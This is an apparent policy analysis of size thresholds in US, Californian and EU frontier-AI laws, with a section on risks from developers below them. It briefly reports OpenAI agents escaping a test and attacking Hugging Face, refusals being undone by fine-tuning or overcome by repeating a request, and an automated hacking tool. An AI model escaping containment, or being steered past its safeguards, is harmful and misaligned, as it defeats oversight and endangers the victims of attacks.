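On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revision that would replace the FRONTIER Act's ban with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal law and override weaker ones. The revised text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The 36-month thresholds in the July bill are therefore the most recent in legislative text.

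*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures about, and audits of, AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu is drafting another bill with a federal floor. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

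A federal floor requires deciding which of two laws is more protective, which is difficult when their thresholds differ. In the table of imaginary companies, the retailer has more duties under California's law and the start-up has more under the FRONTIER Act, so neither law is stricter for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would make the comparison. Congress could let both laws apply and have each company follow the stricter duty, which would preserve protection but give up much of the uniformity the industry wants from a federal law. It could also adopt the lower of the federal and state thresholds for each duty, so that no developer would lose an obligation because of the federal law.

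## Which developers would those thresholds select?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta almost certainly meet every size test described so far, at the highest tier. The results are less clear for companies that train large models but earn little from them, and for companies that earn most of their money from phones, chips or cloud services. Five tests show the differences: the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, California's SB 53, the three tiers of the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's framework, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative trigger of $1 billion a year in AI research.

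Even the leading developers' compute figures are estimates. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, one writer's post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That is 13 times the American threshold, so their developers would stay in the same tier even if the estimate were ten times too high.

### Estimating compute at the boundary

Some developers publish a model's size and the amount of its training data, which is enough to estimate its training compute with the earlier rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate.

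| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (2025) | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 |

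Only Nvidia's model exceeds 10^25. These figures are minimums for the companies, because all five have released newer models and a company meets a compute test if any one of its models does. If DeepSeek's training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, as it has for leading models in general, it would have passed 10^25 in the second half of 2025 and would pass 10^26 in the first half of 2027. But DeepSeek is known for training models with relatively little compute, and American export controls limit its access to chips, so its training compute may be growing more slowly.

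Other developers disclose how many chips they used. Microsoft trained its MAI-1-preview model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they reach 10^25 operations in 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months. The model therefore probably passed the European threshold but may not have passed the American one.

France's Mistral used 3,000 chips for its Large 3 model. At the same speed, Mistral would have needed more than two and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. Its older Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and would have passed 10^25 operations with about 13.6 trillion training tokens, a normal amount for a large model in 2024.

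### Five tests applied to 16 developers

In the next table, "documented" means that a result follows from figures the developer has published. "Estimated" means that it depends on outside calculations or a reasonable guess about undisclosed spending, and "unknown" means that the public figures are not enough to determine it. The European column shows only the compute test, although the Commission can also designate smaller models.

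| Developer | EU: 10^25 | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | $1 billion a year in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes, estimated | Upper tier, estimated | Very large, estimated | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, estimated | Upper tier, estimated | Very large, estimated | Yes, estimated | Yes, estimated |
| Microsoft | Probably, estimated | Unknown; upper tier if over 10^26 | Unknown; large or very large if over 10^26 | Probably, estimated | Probably, estimated |
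| Amazon | Unknown | Unknown; upper tier if over 10^26 | Unknown; large or very large if over 10^26 | Unknown; yes if over 10^25 | Probably, estimated |
| Nvidia | Yes, documented | Unknown; upper tier if over 10^26 | Unknown; large or very large if over 10^26 | Yes, documented | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Unknown | Unknown; upper tier if over 10^26 | Unknown; large or very large if over 10^26 | Unknown; probably yes if over 10^25 | Unknown |
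| Xiaomi | Unknown | Unknown; upper tier if over 10^26 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | Probably, estimated | Probably no duties, estimated | Probably no duties, estimated | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not before it releases a model, estimated | Lower tier at most, estimated | Lowest tier at most, estimated | Unknown | Unknown |
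| Allen Institute for AI | No, estimated | No duties, estimated | No duties, estimated | No, estimated | No, estimated |

Five developers appear to meet every test, which is the low end of the range of five to ten American frontier developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave in 2025. Training compute is the missing figure for most of the rest. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Alibaba and Xiaomi all earn far more than $500 million a year, so training a single model with more than 10^26 operations would put any of them directly into California's upper tier.

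### SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations. Some people have suggested that an xAI training run reached 10^27, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls that claim dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10^26. A tenfold disagreement would be serious for a company near a threshold. For xAI it matters little, because both figures are well above the European threshold, and xAI has almost certainly trained larger models since.

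xAI's merger with SpaceX made little difference to its position in California. SB 53 adds together the revenue of companies with the same controlling owner, and Elon Musk already controlled both. The merger matters more under a law without an affiliate rule, such as one written directly from Anthropic's framework, which does not address affiliates. If xAI were a separate subsidiary there, SpaceX's satellite and rocket income would not count, both because it belongs to another company and because it does not come from AI. xAI would still qualify through its research spending.

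Affiliate rules combine the finances of related companies but not their compute. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates' revenue and spending only for an entity that has itself trained a model above the threshold. So even if Microsoft's stake of about 27 percent in OpenAI amounted to control, OpenAI's models would not make Microsoft a frontier developer. Instead, Microsoft's revenue would count towards OpenAI's tier. The same is true of Amazon and Google, which own shares in Anthropic without controlling it.

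Microsoft and Amazon each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research and technology of all kinds. They don't report how much of that goes to general AI models, but about 3 percent of Microsoft's total would exceed $1 billion.

The FRONTIER Act counts spending "attributable to" AI development or training, and does not clearly limit it to spending on the company's own models. If Amazon builds a data centre in which Anthropic trains Claude, the construction cost might count as Amazon's AI spending and the rent as Anthropic's. This double counting would matter only if Amazon had also trained its own model above 10^26.

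Nvidia's result depends on the meaning of "AI-related revenue" in the $500 million threshold from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Most of Nvidia's income comes from selling AI chips, which is AI-related in any ordinary sense, and training Nemotron-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia would therefore qualify even if it earned nothing from its models. If Anthropic meant only revenue from models, it would need a narrower phrase, and Nvidia's result would change from "documented" to "unknown".

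### A laboratory with no sales

Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, says it plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. If it spent all of that on one training run at $2 per chip-hour, it could buy roughly 2 × 10^27 operations. It could easily have passed 10^26 operations, but outsiders don't know whether it has.

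Suppose it has, and that it spends the $3 billion evenly over three years. It is then a frontier developer under California law and the FRONTIER Act, with duties such as reporting incidents, but it stays in the lowest tier under both because it has no revenue. It also falls just outside Anthropic's framework and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, because both require spending of more than $1 billion in a year and it spends exactly $1 billion.

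Small changes reverse these results:

- If the laboratory spends $1.5 billion in the first year and $750 million in each of the next two, both annual tests cover it after the first year, although its total spending is the same. The FRONTIER Act's 36-month total is $3 billion either way.
- If Congress replaced the "and" between the FRONTIER Act's two money tests with "or", the laboratory would become a large developer without earning anything.
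- If Alphabet, one of its investors, bought a controlling stake, Alphabet's revenue would put it in California's upper tier at once. A minority stake has no such effect.

The EU's rules would still not apply while the laboratory kept its models in-house, because the rules cover models that a developer puts on the European market.

### An open-weight developer and a hedge fund

DeepSeek gives away its models' weights and charges low prices for access, so its own revenue is probably modest for a developer of its rank. If it trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, offered it in the United States and earned $200 million a year, DeepSeek by itself would be in California's lower tier.

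But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, and California's affiliate rule counts the fund's fees toward the AI company's revenue. A fund that manages $10 billion and charges investors 1 percent a year plus a fifth of their gains would earn $200 million if its investments rose by 5 percent, half from the annual charge and half from the gains. Adding the AI company's own $200 million brings the combined revenue to $400 million. If the investments rose by 20 percent, the fund would earn $500 million and the combined revenue would be $700 million. Whether the AI company falls in the upper tier could therefore change from year to year with the Chinese stock market.

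Such changes would matter less under the FRONTIER Act, because it uses three-year totals and a low revenue threshold. Even in bad years, the two companies would easily pass $50 million. DeepSeek's tier would then depend on whether its AI spending had reached $1 billion. The bill counts only amounts paid "in interstate or foreign commerce", and in American law foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries. Imported American chips would probably count, but the salaries of engineers in Hangzhou might not. DeepSeek could then spend well over $1 billion and remain in the lowest tier, while an American developer with the same budget would count as large.

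The first figure to check under Anthropic's framework would be DeepSeek's own AI revenue, which is below $500 million in this example. If affiliates were included, legislators would also have to decide whether High-Flyer's trading profits are "AI-related revenue", because High-Flyer uses machine learning to choose its investments.

### A phone maker that trains models

Xiaomi had about $50 billion in revenue in 2024, mostly from phones, household devices and cars. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, less than 0.3 percent of that. One such run would give Xiaomi the same duties in California as OpenAI, regardless of how many people used the model.

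Under the FRONTIER Act, Xiaomi's research on driver assistance for its cars would count towards the $1 billion in AI spending, though the same doubt about spending in China applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would exclude that research. If "or" joins the FRONTIER Act's money tests, Xiaomi's phone sales alone would make it a large developer once it had trained the model.

Anthropic's framework is the hardest to apply. Xiaomi, for example, builds an AI assistant into its phones and does not charge for it separately, so officials would have to decide how much of its $50 billion in revenue to attribute to AI. If they attributed even 2 percent, Xiaomi would have $1 billion in AI revenue and would be covered. At 0.5 percent, it would have $250 million and would be covered only if its AI research cost more than $1 billion a year.

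### How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26?

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations and two exceeded 10^26, according to estimates cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists more than 30 announced models above 10^25 by June. Two forecasts from that spring show the numbers rising quickly.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
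|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning, April 2025 | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 models | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 models | 61 to 528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. Epoch AI's are the results of a conservative and an aggressive scenario, so the two kinds of range are not equivalent.

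Kumar and Manning start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in past years. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They calculate the number of models in each size group from the compute assigned to it.

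The forecast also assumes a degree of market concentration. If the largest training run uses half of all training compute in a year, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5 percent, up to 20 could. Kumar and Manning expected more developers to join the leaders, which raises their forecast. Epoch AI's conservative scenario instead assumes that only one or two developers keep up the necessary investment.

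The forecasts are reasonably consistent. If Epoch AI's central estimate grows at a constant rate between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 118 at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range. Later evidence is also compatible with rapid growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But a growing share of that spending may go to serving customers, so it does not confirm the forecasts for training.

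These are counts of models, not companies. If 20 developers had each released four models above 10^26, the total would be 80, almost exactly Kumar and Manning's central estimate for 2028. Epoch AI counts each training run once, however many variants the developer makes from it. It therefore counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, as one model, while a regulator might count two.

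The data also have gaps. Epoch AI collects data on "notable" models, which must meet a criterion such as high performance, wide use or many citations. It knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 operations but considered only 156 of them notable. For this reason, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cautions that the collection is not a census. The omissions matter less near the frontier, where new models attract attention, but they will matter more for a fixed threshold as the frontier rises further above it. Models that companies never announce are missing at every level of compute.

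Kumar and Manning found that the number of models selected is more stable when the threshold moves with the frontier. A law covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest training run would select about 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. If the estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for the leading models of 2026 is right, that threshold would now be 1.3 × 10^26, slightly above the fixed American one.

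### Would a 10^25 threshold sweep in start-ups?

On 17 October 2026, a day after the press reported that Anthropic was showing a draft bill to members of Congress, David Sacks attacked the bill's compute threshold. He asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

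Sacks is right about the compute threshold by itself. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can already afford, and Kumar and Manning expect more than 100 models above that level by the end of 2028. But Anthropic's framework covers only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The next table applies the compute threshold alone and the full framework to four imaginary companies.

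| Company | 10^25 alone | 10^25 plus either money test |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up raises $100 million, spends $28 million on a 2 × 10^25 model and earns $20 million | Covered | Not covered |
| A growing company trains the same model and earns $300 million from AI | Covered | Not covered |
| A software company earns $8 billion, $600 million of it from AI, and trains the same model | Covered | Covered |
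| A laboratory spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, trains the same model and earns nothing | Covered | Covered |

The revenue and spending thresholds exclude the companies that Sacks says he is worried about. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing could pay for about 72 training runs of 10^25 operations, so a start-up that has just crossed the compute threshold is usually far below the spending threshold. The growing company would qualify if its AI revenue doubled to $600 million, but few people would still call it a small start-up.

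The compute threshold will also become easier to meet faster than the money thresholds. Cheaper chips make 10^25 operations easier to reach every year, while a fixed amount of money loses value only with inflation. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. The compute test will therefore exclude fewer companies over time, until the money tests account for nearly all exclusions.

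Part of Sacks's objection still holds. As software companies add AI to ordinary products, more of their revenue becomes AI-related. Training a 10^25 FLOP model would cost such a company very little, and could give it the duties of a frontier developer even if the model were far behind the frontier. In time the framework could cover many large, established software companies in Silicon Valley, though not most of its start-ups. Raising the compute threshold, which Anthropic's proposed yearly review of the criteria would allow, would prevent this more directly than raising the revenue threshold.

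Whether the bill kept the money tests is less certain. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that it kept them. Baker Botts includes the money tests in its description of the framework but does not say that the bill repeats them. If the bill used the 10^25 threshold alone, Sacks's prediction would be much stronger.

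Anthropic has not publicly settled the question. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to critics of the draft bill on preemption, the power to block models, the level of harm that triggers action, and the lessons of recent incidents. thezvi quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and none of these points concerns company size. Most of the critics had objected that the bill was too weak. Their complaints in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* concern its limits on state and federal power, not the number of companies it covers.

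Sacks had made similar accusations a year earlier, when he blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said harmed start-ups. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 Amodei went further and wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies, Fortune reports.

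Sacks's idea of the frontier is much narrower than any of the five tests. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he told Amodei and Altman that their companies had a "duopoly" by market share, revenue growth and model capability, and objected to evaluators policing the competitors behind them. A law based on that description would protect start-ups, but it would also exempt Google and SpaceX, which have the money and chips to match the leaders. He gave no numbers, so a company with a rising market share could not tell in advance when it would be covered.

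### How regulators learn the figures

Every test in the table depends first on the developer's own calculation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must register once it qualifies as large, but one that wrongly believes it falls short will not. Officials may therefore know least about the companies closest to the threshold, where a mistake is most likely to matter.

Total revenue is the easiest figure to check for listed companies, which publish audited accounts, but private companies can keep it secret for a long time. California's tiers for 2026 depend on revenue in 2025, but Anthropic published its 2025 accounts only in October 2026, when it prepared to sell shares. OpenAI's accounts became public because a journalist obtained them. Both companies were so far above $500 million that nobody seriously doubted which tier they were in, but outsiders could doubt the tier of a private company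 with revenue of $480 million or $520 million.

AI spending and AI revenue are harder to check, because companies aren't required to report them as separate totals. The FRONTIER Act would also make developers recalculate their position every month, while listed American companies report quarterly, so an outsider could be several months behind. Regulators could solve much of this by requiring any company with a model above the compute threshold to submit an auditor's statement of its relevant spending, even if it claims to be below the money thresholds.

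Financial accounts can also help estimate a developer's compute, but they only set an upper limit on how much it could have bought. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, less than 2 percent of that would pay for a run of 10^26 operations. Anthropic could therefore afford such a run, but its spending doesn't prove that it carried one out. The limit is more useful for companies with little money, because it can rule them out. A start-up that has raised only $20 million could not have paid the market price for 10^26 operations, unless a partner gave it computing power.

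When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders look for indirect evidence. To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of companies known to have enough chips, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance. It then searched public rankings for other models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed the threshold. This search works while good scores require a lot of compute, but as training becomes more efficient, a model well below 10^25 may also score well. The results can therefore identify candidates for investigation but cannot settle a legal dispute. The method also misses models that a company uses only internally.

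A regulator could go further and inspect training records, or ask cloud companies how many chips a developer rented. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers would exploit unclear counting rules to stay just below a compute threshold, and that officials would respond with intrusive audits that heavily burden both sides without making anyone safer. This is a reason to prefer money tests, because accountants have established methods for them. But every enacted law in the earlier table uses compute as its first test, so the regulators enforcing them cannot avoid the problem.

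Inspection is hardest when the developer is abroad. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative before they offer a general-purpose model there, so officials have someone to ask. Kumar and Manning note that neither European nor American rules would apply to models trained and released only in another country, such as China. Some of the models they forecast would therefore exceed a threshold without creating any legal duties.

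Publishing weights complicates this, because people in Europe and America can download a Chinese model within minutes. The FRONTIER Act covers models made available or used in American commerce, so on paper it could apply to DeepSeek. But DeepSeek is private and publishes no full accounts, and American officials have no authority to search its offices in Hangzhou. They could check Alibaba's revenue in its published reports, but would still have to ask Alibaba how many operations it used to train its models.

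## What risks come from developers below the thresholds?

A size threshold exempts some developers on the assumption that they are less dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom of California questioned that assumption when he vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

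Newsom's prediction that small models could be as dangerous as large ones is easier to test now than it was in 2024. His claim about false security depends on how people respond to the law. A law that covers only part of a danger still reduces that part, so it does harm only if people stop worrying about the rest or if risky work moves to exempt developers. Newsom gave no evidence of either. A year later he signed SB 53, which has lighter duties but the same compute threshold, so it doesn't cover those small models either.

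### Small models that match large ones

Newsom was right that a model's size can be a poor guide to its abilities. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Less than seven months earlier, xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times as many. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, Grok 4 took about nine times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is also below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

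Newsom's advisers also used the word "frontier" for models below California's threshold. In the report he requested, Bommasani and colleagues list DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. A version of R1 released two months later took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a twenty-fifth of SB 53's threshold.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Open-weight models give a rough idea of how soon a new ability reaches developers that never paid for a frontier training run, because anyone can download and build on them. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 percent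 of simulated comparisons. Requiring a higher score would have raised the average to six months.

The true lag may be longer, since closed developers do not always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers concentrate on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies host open-weight models for private tests, and a poor setup can lower a model's score.

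The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in carrying out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, some suitable for novices with technical training and others for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

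Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with frontier closed models.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: many general benchmarks | The best one available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI: short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI: short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
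| AISI: The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry: Epoch AI's index of cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A model that trails on average can still do much better on its best attempt. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while the best American models completed 28.5. But in one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that only three months earlier.

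*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, concludes that open-weight models lack reliability over long operations more than they lack knowledge. Repeating an attempt is cheap and can partly make up for this. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). AISI estimated that a full-length run of GLM-5.2 costs $46, so ten attempts would cost $460. On a real network, however, every failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice.

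### Distillation and fine-tuning

A developer can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Suppose it collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, these 5 billion tokens cost $50,000. Training an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on them takes about 6 × 32 billion × 5 billion, or 9.6 × 10^20, operations. At the chip speed and price used earlier, that costs about $1,300, compared with $139 million for a run of 10^26 operations. In a real project, the developer would also have to pay for staff and failed experiments.

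A compute threshold would probably leave out most of what made the distilled model capable. The counting rule that Erben and colleagues proposed would exclude the operations of the stronger model it learned from, because the stronger model's answers do not depend on the distilled model's current state.

Distillation can teach a model only what is in the answers its developer collects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, and suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly at developing cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, so a company copying their answers would collect few useful examples. But Kimi K3 might instead be weaker because Moonshot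 had less computing power.

A law that covers only the largest developers could still slow distillation by requiring them to detect customers who copy answers on a large scale. This would indirectly affect developers that the law exempts.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or $58 worth of computing. It can teach the model a new skill or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. AISI finds that people with access to the weights can often easily undo the safety training that produces these refusals. Sometimes users can get around refusals without changing the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

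### Specialised biological models

Some biology models fit Newsom's phrase "smaller, specialized models" well. Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA instead of ordinary text, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, a forty-fifth of the 10^26 threshold. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but because the weights are public, others could try to fine-tune the model on them.

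President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which would have covered a model like Evo 2. SB 53 has no such threshold. The EU can designate smaller models as systemic risks, but only if they are general-purpose, and a DNA model probably is not.

These models fall outside the rules, but they are not necessarily as dangerous as large ones. A person who wanted to make a biological weapon would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A novice might get more help from a general model that can explain each step and correct mistakes, and the best of those come from the largest developers. The danger could be greatest if someone combined the two kinds of model, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a capable agent and a weaker model with biological knowledge. This danger is still a forecast, but criminals already use cheap models for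 cyberattacks.

### Where the incidents of 2026 arose

Most of the serious accidents during AI development in 2026 involved the largest developers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. A law limited to the very largest developers would have covered OpenAI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites the attack as a case of AI completing every stage of a real intrusion by itself. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but OpenAI itself disclosed the attack.

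Some of the year's incidents arose in tests that Irregular ran as a contractor. No developer threshold covers Irregular, and lowering the threshold would not change this, because Irregular tests other companies' models instead of training frontier models of its own. A law for developers could still reach such tests by making developers responsible for how their contractors isolate a model.

Criminal attacks support Newsom's argument better than laboratory accidents do. In November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned about a free program that uses AI to automate computer break-ins. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one, describe a goal in ordinary language and let it work with little supervision. It works with Claude and GPT models, but attackers mostly used Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI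 says attackers chose them for their abilities, low price and lack of noticeable safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing.

Some of these attackers gained privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, they stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

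A lower compute threshold would not have covered the individual engineer who wrote ARTEX. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) identifies him as Li Puhua. Li says he is not responsible for crimes committed with the program. He withdrew it in October, but other people kept distributing copies, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet. Newsom was therefore right that cheap models can help people do serious harm, but in this case much of the added danger came from the software around the models.

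The theft of 67,000 people's data, though a serious crime, was also less harmful than the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent, which Ball and Ramakrishnan summarise as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

Nobody can reliably count incidents by developer size, because attackers do not usually disclose which model they used. For example, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department without naming any models.

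### The case for covering only the frontier

Supporters of narrow coverage can answer that new dangers usually appear first in the most advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route.

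Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some weaknesses in the test. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. These are reasons not to assume that the models could break into any well-protected company, but they do not explain why the older model failed.

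Irregular saw the same order on its test of long cyber operations. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed frontier models began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed later in the year. A regulator that supervised only the leading developers would therefore have had several months' warning. It might get no such warning about specialised biological models, because a small laboratory could develop a dangerous one without a frontier developer doing so first.

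Regulators also have few experts. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect technical skill to remain scarce in government even if money is not. An agency with 40 specialists could assign eight to each of five developers, but only one to every two developers if it had to supervise 80. Broad coverage could then mean that nobody examines the most dangerous models carefully.

Finally, the lag gives defenders time to prepare. They have less time than the full lag, because it starts when a model is released and the public may learn what the model can do only later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open-weight models trail it by four to seven months, they will have similar abilities between January and April 2027. An organisation that first learned of the danger from AISI's December announcement would have one to four months to prepare. Requiring large developers to disclose dangerous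 abilities earlier would give defenders more time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for large companies may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. Models well behind the frontier might then help many people make biological weapons. A second set of company-based rules could cover the developers of such models if their number were manageable, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would stay so for long. Governments might also restrict who could possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously limit personal liberty and probably have little effect unless other countries cooperated. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate the remaining risks. They would still keep special rules for the largest developers, whose models would continue to pose new risks.

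### Ways to cover everyone else

Legislators could give every developer a few light duties, such as reporting serious incidents and notifying the authorities before publishing a model's weights. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal, without new powers specific to AI. Z.ai has already shown that a short delay before publication is practical. In August 2026, it postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But American legislators would find it hard to enforce a notification rule in China. The duties would also need a lower limit, or a student who spent $58 on fine-tuning might have to file a report.

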